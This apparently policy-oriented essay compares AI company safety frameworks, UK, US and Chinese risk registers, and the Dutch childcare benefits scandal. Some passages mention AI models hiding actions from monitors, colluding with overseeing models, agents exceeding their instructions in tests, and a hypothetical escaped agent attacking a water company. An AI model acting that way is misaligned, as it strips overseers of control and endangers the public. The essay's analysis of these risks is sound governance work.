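The new review could in principle do the same job, but it starts from the existing categories, and a new danger can be added only once it has a plausible causal path and a workable test. Finding that path requires early, speculative work. This work was an explicit task under the framework in 2023, but since the 2025 change, a broader assessment might or might not include it.

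Anthropic, by contrast, publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must state how the company decided which catastrophic risks to assess and judge the overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models pose little danger partly on the grounds that "threat modeling is sufficient", so the company has to defend its list of ways such a model could cause harm as complete. Critics can then challenge a specific argument, but the claim covers only misalignment and cannot reveal a danger in another field.

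### A second list for regulators

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its frameworks in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The document is OpenAI's public safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and it also summarises the company's safety policy under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

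These are the four risks that the EU code names. The code also expects companies to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. OpenAI describes a broad process for identifying risks, with input from academics, industry and governments, but the process produced only the code's four. Perhaps no other risk was serious enough, or perhaps companies have little incentive to add to a list once a regulator supplies one.

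Not every risk on this list has a threshold. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing danger each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. At the highest tier for loss of control, for example, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide its actions from the people monitoring it. Harmful manipulation has no tiers, so OpenAI sets no level of this risk at which it would have to delay or withdraw a model. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

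OpenAI's definition of manipulation is also narrow. It refers to the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. That fits a government that floods social media with false stories much better than a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it without anyone planning the effect. The case of ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 bears on whether this mattered in practice, but the definition dates from 2026, so it can't count as a prediction of that case.

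### Fifty deaths in a single incident

The lists also differ in how much harm they require. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". OpenAI wrote this definition to meet legal requirements, including SB 53. The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars, but its definition has no single-incident condition.

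Suppose an AI-run cyberattack on a port causes $1.2 billion in losses, which passes the $1 billion threshold. Now suppose criminals use the same model for 20,000 separate frauds, each costing the victim $60,000. The total is again $1.2 billion, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none of them meets the threshold, and the definition has a threshold gap.

A regulator might read "incident" more broadly. If one gang ran all 20,000 frauds as a campaign, the regulator could count the campaign as one incident. The same might apply if one faulty chatbot update harmed thousands of users in the same week, since the harm would have a common cause. This reading becomes less convincing as the causes multiply. Losses from thousands of unrelated criminals, or a gradual decline in people's skills, would be hard to describe as a single incident.

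OpenAI's wording could in theory cover accumulated harm, because it introduces the single-incident test with the word "including", which leaves room for other severe harms. But the document gives no figure for harm that builds up over months or years, so it is hard to say when a company would have to act.

The experts' survey used a looser rule, under which one expert already counted AI-assisted scams as catastrophic because losses exceeded $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would take ten years to reach $200 billion, the lowest figure that could count as "hundreds of billions" under the Preparedness Framework. Even then, they might fail its fifth criterion, because governments and banks could still act against fraud.

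In its own policy, Anthropic uses the term "catastrophe" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and avoids defining it numerically. It addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. A slow collapse could fit the policy's description of catastrophe, but Anthropic's four thresholds all concern what AI systems can do or how people rely on them, and none depends on how much damage has built up in society.

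### One model at a time

Most of these rules apply to individual models. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". Anthropic assesses each model that its risk reports cover, though it may group similar ones. This approach suits dangers such as help with bioweapons, where a tester can question one model and judge its answers.

It works less well for systems of several interacting AIs. A retailer's purchasing agent, a supplier's sales agent and a bank's credit agent might come from three different developers. Each could pass its own tests, but together they could keep raising orders, prices and loans until the retailer cannot pay. No agent would have resisted shutdown, manipulated a voter or attacked a computer, so the failure would fit none of the EU code's four headings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* described the same difficulty in systems whose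 components all comply with the rules.

The argument for including a taxonomy of multi-agent systems in EU instruments is that a regulator can't assign responsibility for such a system without first knowing, for instance, whether one company controls the agents or they meet on an open market, and whether they run on the same model. Agents that share a model can all fail for the same reason. A list of what a single model can do doesn't capture either distinction.

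Existing frameworks address part of the problem. OpenAI's policy covers "any agentic system" that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it, and its entry on undermining safeguards includes a model that colludes with the models meant to oversee it. These provisions apply to systems inside one company and don't make anyone responsible for the retailer, the supplier and the bank together.

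Competition between AI companies is another danger that doesn't come from any one model, and it appears in the frameworks mainly as a reason for exceptions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this structural pressure, and neither company sets a threshold for when it has become too strong.

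### The case for a short list

A company can test and enforce only what it can measure. If a framework required OpenAI to stop work whenever a model might "harm society", staff could argue about every release, and no test could settle the argument. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles many lesser risks elsewhere. Anthropic also says it wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

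Making even one danger measurable takes considerable work, and few social harms have a definition nearly as exact as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic also has to define "doubles", which here means that two years of normal progress happen in one. If computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, double speed would make it 81 times as effective.

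Long lists may also contain promises that companies won't keep. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

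OpenAI's cybersecurity category shows that a narrow entry can lead a company to pause work on a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level. The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published eleven days later, reported that many Astra workloads remained paused until they met stricter security rules, while some that already met them continued. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models did.

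These are expensive measures, and a general entry for "misuse of technology" would probably not have prompted them. The category was not the only cause, since OpenAI attributed the changes to the break-in at Hugging Face as well as to Astra's abilities. The framework also wasn't fully ready. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical, but in August 2026 it was still planning the revision and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Four weeks later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its newer training safeguards.

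The dangers that are easiest to measure may not be the most important, which is the weakness of the measurement argument. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research. One reason it gives is that this field is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". Its better reason is that faster AI research could speed up every other threat on its list. If ease of testing were the only reason, a breakthrough in automated weapons design could go untested just because it was harder to test.

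A company can also assign responsibility for a danger and set a threshold for it even if no test predicts the danger before release. OpenAI already says that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation. It could decide in advance what level of observed harm would require the Safety Advisory Group to review a model, much as drug regulators review a medicine when reports of side effects increase. OpenAI would have to count cases of harm, but it would not have to predict how millions of people will respond to a chatbot.

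## National risk assessments: where governments place AI

National governments also keep risk registers, which can include harms that no single AI company controls. Britain is a useful case because it publishes a register, explains how it scores each risk, and keeps a second list for problems that develop slowly. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is the public version of a classified assessment of the country's most serious risks.

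The Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that every risk has a lead department. This is the department that handles the subject day to day. It estimates how likely the risk is and how much damage it could do, and makes sure that plans exist.

### Scoring a worst case

Officials score the *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each risk, which is the worst version that is still plausible after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the pandemic scenario is an unknown disease that makes up to half the population ill. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessments.

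Each scenario gets two scores:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power cut also scores 5 for impact but is much less likely.

This method suits sudden, separate events. A flood has a place, a beginning and an end, so a planner can estimate how many pumps, beds and water tankers it would need. But an entry can have an owner and a score and still describe the wrong event. Britain had based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza, and the government did not extend its planning to all five routes of transmission until after COVID-19.

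The scores are also coarse. If AI tools raised the chance of a cyberattack from 6% to 24%, its likelihood score would still be 4. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. Read literally, this rule gives the same score to an event that does moderate harm in one dimension and an event that does moderate harm in all seven, so a reader could not tell from the score which event crosses categories.

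Loss of control raises a further difficulty. Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and of all other risks over five. Suppose an AI agent has a 30% chance of disabling a water company's systems at least once in five years, and the danger stays constant over that time. As an accident, this scores 5. Over two years the chance is

1 − 0.7^(2/5) ≈ 0.13

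or about 13%, so as a malicious risk it scores 4. An agent that breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to is neither an ordinary accident nor an ordinary attack, and its score would depend on which of the two officials decided it resembled more.

### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers only *acute* risks. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis described these as "discrete events requiring an emergency response" in *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer to Parliament. *Chronic* risks are continuous problems that wear down the economy, national security or people's way of life. The government's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance (germs that medicines no longer kill) and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

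The UK's National Risk Register first included AI in 2023, according to Tech Monitor, which reported that ministers faced accusations of not knowing how to respond to AI. The next edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), was published in January 2025 and classed AI as a chronic risk. It covers chronic risks in its chapter on methods, well before the chapter that summarises individual acute risks.

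In July 2025, the UK Government published a separate assessment of chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which lists 26 risks in seven themes. AI comes under technology and cyber security, alongside cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. That theme also includes end-to-end encryption, but the entry covers the effects of using encryption, not AI discoveries that weaken it. Several harms that AI can worsen appear under other themes: fraud under security, disinformation under society, and skills shortages under the economy.

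The analysis gives no probability scores, on the grounds that they work less well for risks that are "systemic and enduring". It draws on a research review, workshops about possible futures, and a map of which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. It ends with a cross-cutting analysis. The method therefore included looking for interactions between risks, which counts against the view that governments simply overlook them.

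The analysis is much less useful for prompting action. It describes its remedies as examples that "may not represent current government policy", and the government promised a new edition only by the end of the current Parliament, while AI changes faster than that. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update* by Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, cited tests by the AI Security Institute, a government research body. The tests found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows more than fivefold in a year. "Chronic" is an odd label for a technology that changes so quickly, even if many of its effects on society are slow.

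### The 2026 register

The current register, published on 14 July 2026, lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Seven risks are new, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). They include cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and "digital resilience failure", a mass computer outage like the one the security company CrowdStrike caused in July 2024.

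Another new entry is interference in democratic processes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, it covers attacks on election systems, harassment of candidates, leaks of stolen information and the "deterioration of the online information space". Such deterioration is usually gradual, so its inclusion suggests that the line between acute and chronic risks is flexible, and that officials can add a slow problem to the register when they can describe an emergency it might produce.

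AI remains a chronic risk and appears in the register mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The UK Government says in its guide that AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and make them easier to launch. The owner of each risk must also show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events and worsen them. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *National Security* that every update encourages policymakers to look for linked and compound risks. These rules are sensible, and OpenAI's frameworks have no general equivalent.

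Loss of control does not appear to have an entry. Neither the guide nor the Cabinet Office's announcement mentions one. The additions they describe concern cyberattacks, outages, elections, the criminal justice system and the gas network. The classified assessment may differ, because the government keeps some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

Climate change, like AI, is a chronic risk, but the sudden events it makes worse, such as heatwaves and floods, have their own entries in the register, each with a score and a lead department. AI-assisted cyberattacks now have something similar. An AI agent that acts outside human control seems to be covered only by the chronic entry, although its escape could be just as sudden.

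### Parliament asks about loss of control

On 20 February 2026, the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question on whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) replied five days later in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, without promising an entry. Jarvis noted that the 2025 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis already covered AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

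The government had therefore identified the risk. But Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for the scenarios and did not say who would lead the response if one happened. The national register's rules would require a lead department to provide that information.

The science department received two questions about loss of control on the same day. One asked how the government coordinated its preparations, and the other asked whether departments shared a definition. In March, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opened both answers with the same words, saying that many experts take the possibility seriously. The answer on coordination also referred to research at the AI Security Institute. The security service MI5 had named loss of control as a potential future threat in October 2025, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. By March 2026, at least four public bodies were discussing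 the risk. This is reason to suspect an ownership gap, but not proof, since several bodies can work on a danger under a clear leader.

Public planning for an emergency became more specific in September. After OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported that AI agents exceeded their instructions during tests, Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes. One concerns AI and biological security, and the other will build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

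In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider covering loss of control in the legal regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. They would also look at how to identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. On 1 December, Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted urgent international agreement on the danger.

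These plans treat loss of control as an emergency that officials must be ready for, which is how the government defines an acute risk. They also place much of the work under cybersecurity. A fair argument for this is Narayan's statement that existing security advice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. Yet Narayan also said that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. If both statements are right, the advice existed, but the required standards did not ensure that organisations followed it.

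### One ransomware attack in two documents

A scenario in the Chronic Risks Analysis shows how the division between acute and chronic risks affects an AI risk. In it, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. Attacks become more frequent and severe, and companies try to hire more people to defend their systems. There are too few skilled workers, so many companies remain exposed.

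This scenario combines three chronic risks: cyber threats, AI and skills shortages. The UK Government uses it to illustrate an exercise for organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random to reveal unexpected connections, and writes short stories about how they might interact. It then works out the consequences over up to 20 years and chooses its three most important responses. This is a good way to find an interaction gap, but the exercise is voluntary, and organisations don't have to report their findings or act on them.

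If one of the attacks hits a water company, it counts as an acute risk in the 2026 register. In the register's scenario, an attacker enters the systems that run the company's equipment and releases destructive software, leaving the company unable to monitor or control it. Recovery could take several months. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a "moderate" impact, which can mean up to 200 deaths, 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds in costs. The lead department can use this scenario to plan for specific needs, such as how many people would need bottled water and for how long.

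The causes are harder to see in this version. AI may have raised the likelihood, and the shortage of skilled workers may have lengthened the recovery, but the two scores don't show either effect separately. The register also gives cyberattacks on data centres and police systems the same scores as the attack on water. One AI tool could make all three more likely at once. A water company that loses its systems can normally bring in outside specialists, but it might have to wait if data centres and police forces need them at the same time.

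The government's guide partly deals with this by telling organisations to check whether their plans would still work if several emergencies, such as power and water failures, happened together. To prepare for the analysis's scenario, they would also need to check whether they were all counting on the same few experts.

If an AI agent carried out the attack without instructions from anyone, the water supply would fail in the same way, and the plan for bottled water would be just as useful. But the attack would have to be stopped differently, because police could not arrest or negotiate with the attacker. Officials would need to know which company ran the agent, whether that company could shut it down, and whether copies were running elsewhere. If the register had an entry for loss of control, a department would have the job of finding this out beforehand.

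### The case for separate registers

Emergency planners need scenarios they can rehearse. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to take part in Operation Albiston Shadow, a multi-day exercise to test Britain's response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as hacking and sabotage. Its planners can decide which systems fail and what each participant knows. They could not script "AI changes the economy" in this way, because it doesn't start with a single event and an emergency team could not end it.

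A short register is also easier to maintain. The 2026 edition dropped the loss of Russian gas supplies because Britain now relies on them less. Decisions to drop an entry would rarely be this clear in a list of every social trend. Specialist registers can hold more detail. The *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), from the UK Health Security Agency, uses a similar method to the national register but covers only health hazards. The science department's AI register could do the same for AI.

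Some emergency preparations work whatever the cause. The UK Government plans for consequences that many risks share, and maintains stockpiles and expert response teams that it can use in any emergency. A hospital that loses electricity needs a working generator whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent caused the power cut. These shared preparations are the best reason to doubt that every AI danger needs its own entry.

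Even with separate lists for acute and chronic risks, the government needs a way to move a risk from one to the other. It requires the owners of acute risks already on the register to consider AI, but a new kind of emergency has no owner until someone adds it. The government could reasonably leave job losses from AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis and add the risk of an escaped AI agent to the register.

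Chronic risks would still have no equivalent of the register's scores. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report on its resilience plan describes "large, overlapping risks" from AI to the economy, jobs and social trust, and says the government is still exploring them. A department could monitor such harms without running emergency exercises for them. For example, it could publish the number of jobs lost to AI each year and set the number at which ministers must respond. Without such a threshold, the chronic list doesn't show when a risk requires a response.

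### American assessments by industry

The United States has asked agencies to assess AI risks industry by industry. A December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 17 AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and finance. It checked whether each assessment documented its method, identified how the industry used AI, identified the risks, evaluated their severity, proposed remedies, and matched the remedies to the risks.

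None of the assessments fully completed all six steps. The agencies had identified uses of AI, but none had fully evaluated the level of risk by considering both how likely an event was and how much harm it could do. They therefore lacked a sound basis for matching remedies to risks. The GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve the guidance it had issued for the assessments.

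Unlike Britain's register, the American assessments did not give a likelihood and an impact for each risk. But they covered AI directly, in the industries where its failure could cut off essential services, while the British register mostly mentions AI as an influence on other events. Dividing the work by industry can hide a cause of failure that several industries share, such as one faulty AI model that power companies, water companies and banks all use.

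### China's wider scheme

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, covers much more than emergencies. It separates risks from flaws in the technology, risks from its use, and the wider social effects of that use. It lists loss of control alongside disruption to employment and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. In Britain, these risks are spread across several places, if they are listed at all. The framework is non-binding guidance. It was published several months after the spring 2025 episode in which ChatGPT flattered users, so it does not count as a warning of that incident.

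The Chinese framework proposes grading AI risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could receive a high grade because of its reach, even if no single conversation amounted to an emergency. Britain scores events, so a harm without a clear event is difficult to score.

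## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: from a risk score to the fall of a government

For years, Dutch tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Critics often cite it as a case of discrimination by algorithm, because officials used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check. The scandal is older than the AI risk lists described so far, so it is fairer to ask whether the laws and warnings of the time gave anyone a reason to stop it.

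### How the model chose claims

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents cover part of the cost themselves. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office ran a risk-scoring model every month before paying childcare and rent benefits. The finance ministry described the model to parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained it on thousands of past claims that they had judged correct or incorrect, and it calculated which features were more common among the incorrect ones. It then scored every claim from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Caseworkers checked as many of the highest-scoring new and changed claims as they had time for.

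For childcare benefit, the inputs included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. A small personal contribution often raised the score, because caseworkers had found more errors in such claims.

Caseworkers, not the model, decided whether anyone received a benefit, and they didn't know the score or why a claim had reached them. But selection could harm claimants even if their claims were correct, because new claimants waited a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment, and existing claimants waited for any increase.

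The model had a yes-or-no input for whether the claimant was Dutch, and dual nationals counted as Dutch. The benefits office included it partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality. A "no" raised the risk score by an amount that depended on the other inputs. The office removed this input from the childcare model in October 2018. Another input measured how long ago a claimant's citizen service number had become active, which showed roughly how long an immigrant had lived in the country.

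An official study from April 2022, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compared the parents whom caseworkers checked after the model had selected them with all recipients of childcare benefit:

| | Selected parents | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

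Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. People on low incomes receive the highest benefits, so they can also be overpaid the most.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), it found that the benefits office had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities that it did not need, used nationality in the risk model, and used it to search for organised fraud. The authority held that the risk model and the fraud searches were also discriminatory. In 2022 it fined the ministry another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which held data on more than 244,000 people.

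### From a small error to the cabinet's resignation

Once a claim reached a caseworker, the parent had to prove, for example, how many hours they worked and that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. In a second *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the ministry admitted that a missing document or a small unpaid part of that share could invalidate the whole claim. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't show that she had paid the last €200 of her share might have to repay all of it.

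The official *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* covers 26,054 checks of childcare claims that the model selected between 2014 and 2019. Caseworkers stopped the benefit in 39% of these checks, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%.

Parents who couldn't repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority refused one to anyone it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence". According to the Ministerie van Financiën, officials often applied this label with too little evidence, or too readily once a debt passed a certain amount. Debt collection could then leave a family below the subsistence level. In some cases the tax authority also refused to take part in a voluntary debt settlement.

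Some affected families also lost custody of their children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) described two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had recently returned to their parents from foster care. It also reported that the government would not, for now, carry out its promised reassessment of the files of all the children taken into care. Without that review, it is hard to know how often a benefit debt contributed to a child's removal. According to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable in November 2026 for harm to the children of one affected parent.

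The scandal became widely known in September 2018. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and ministers for legislation that left no room for individual circumstances, officials for pursuing whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters, and administrative courts for upholding the harsh practice for years. Prime minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election in which his party won the most seats.

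An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000. By the deadline at the end of 2023, about 69,600 parents had applied for redress. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the redress budget was approaching €12 billion, including money not yet spent. The government aims to finish by the end of 2027 but will probably miss that date, and each year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

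*Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000 in compensation, for a total of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and real victims waited longer for help as a result. The ministry didn't expressly deny the findings but said that nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file.

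### Who could see each step

| Step | Who could see it | What limited their view |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the model | Data analysts at the benefits office | They evaluated its technical performance and financial yield, but until late 2019 hardly examined whom it selected. |
| Demand for repayment | Caseworkers, and judges if a parent appealed | Caseworkers didn't know the risk score. Only 206 of the 26,054 childcare checks led to an appeal in court. |
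| Debt | The tax authority's collectors | They relied on a fraud label that often had little evidence behind it. |
| Family breakdown | Local authorities, child protection services and family courts | They met a family in crisis, and had no power over the benefit decision behind the debt. |
| Political crisis | Parliament and the cabinet | They depended on information from the ministry responsible for the failures. |

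This is an ownership gap, because each office had a legitimate task and none was responsible for what happened to a family from start to finish. A judge could see that a repayment was harsh, but not that a model had directed caseworkers towards single parents on low incomes. The analysts could have seen that pattern, but would not have known that a family later lost its home.

"Unfair discrimination", one of the MIT repository's 24 kinds of risk, describes the first step well but not the rest. About four in five of the selected parents had Dutch nationality, and the all-or-nothing rule could ruin them too. The cabinet resigned over the conduct of the whole state, including its laws and courts. A discrimination entry in a risk register would not have led anyone to plan for that.

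### How much the model caused

The scandal could have happened without the model. Wrongful accusations date back to 2005, eight years before officials started using it. The benefits office also chose whom to check in other ways. It selected some claims simply because the amount was high. It also investigated childcare providers suspected of helping parents commit fraud, and then often checked all the parents who used them. The Ministry of Finance told parliament that officials did not use the model in these group investigations.

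Four months later, however, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* disclosed that officials had added the model's scores to the files of a screening team that helped decide when to open such investigations. The model may therefore have had some influence on those investigations too.

Of the 20,022 parents whose childcare claims the model selected from 2014 to 2019, the redress agency had recognised 4,451 as victims by January 2024, some of them provisionally. Those 4,451 are about 17% of the 26,000 in the early estimate. This percentage is only a rough guide to the model's share of the harm, because it leaves out 2013, for which records are incomplete, and includes parents whom the model selected in one year but who were harmed by a different kind of check in another. The NRC's findings also suggest that some of the 4,451 were not victims.

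The most direct test is *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of 2,400 files, half selected by the model and half by other checks. For childcare benefit, staff had selected the comparison claims because the amounts were high. After excluding files that researchers had chosen because the claimant was a recognised victim, the study counted 146 victims among 500 parents in the model's group and 145 among 500 in the comparison group. It found no sign that caseworkers treated the model's selections more harshly. Benefits office caseworkers who had not handled the model's cases reviewed the files, and two outside professors validated the design and results.

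This is good evidence that the harshness came from the rules and the way officials applied them. It doesn't rule out an effect from the model, because the researchers deliberately took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group. The sample therefore can't show whether the model led to far more stopped benefits than other methods did.

Staff capacity set the number of checks, so without the model caseworkers might have checked about as many claims, but from different families. With the model, they cut or stopped 63 of every 100 benefits they checked. The official data don't show what that figure would have been with random checks. If it had been 20, to take a made-up number, the model would have greatly increased the number of families that lost money, because it was good at finding errors.

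The strict rules also influenced the model, because staff kept training it on the results of their own checks. A claim they rejected over a trivial fault could become another example of an incorrect claim, and the model could then flag more parents whose claims were likely to have similar faults. This is an interaction gap, since a review of the software alone might have found its predictions accurate, and a review of the law alone would not have shown which families it would harm.

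The evidence suggests that the scandal could have happened without the model, but that the model directed checks towards people with little money to absorb a mistake. An unexpected demand for €10,000 is bad for a couple earning €60,000 a year, but it can ruin a single parent earning €15,000.

### Would a legality check have been enough?

The existing category may have been adequate, and officials may have ignored it. Dutch privacy law already prohibited the unnecessary use of personal data and made the finance minister responsible. In 2013, the year the model came into use, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality input. After the benefits office explained it, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The benefits office could have acted on this specific warning. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection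 authority, later said that the unlawful use of data in an algorithm had breached people's right not to be discriminated against, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

The privacy rule passes the test used here because it existed beforehand, had an owner and required something specific, but the owner failed to follow it. Managers approved the model's privacy assessment only in March 2021, after they had abandoned the model. The regulator was also slow. It received a tip about nationality data in April 2017 and published its findings in July 2020.

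A check for discrimination is less likely to have prevented the scandal. The benefits office removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018. In one month of 2019, about 21% of the parents with the 1,000 highest scores still lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of other claimants. That 21% was almost the same as the share among parents selected from 2015 to 2019. Other inputs, such as income and single parenthood, may have produced much the same result. A check that only looked for a nationality field would have passed the 2019 model, but a check of the people selected could have caught the problem.

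Even a strong discrimination check would have left the repayment rule in place for everyone else. A lawyer reviewing that rule in 2015 might have approved it, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019. But some practices were unlawful even under that reading. When information was missing, caseworkers had to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping a benefit, but in some procedures they stopped it the day they sent the reminder.

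A legality check also needs someone willing to act on it. Sandra Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of redress, was a lawyer at the tax authority in 2017. She advised that year that the authority had acted wrongly in one group investigation and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

### Dutch oversight since the scandal

The benefits office permanently stopped using the model in July 2020. The office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, has a policy on algorithms meant to prevent the same mistakes. By December 2024 it was testing a new selection model for rent benefit, and assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights were due before regular use. It had also abolished the letters that reminded claimants and stopped their benefit at the same time.

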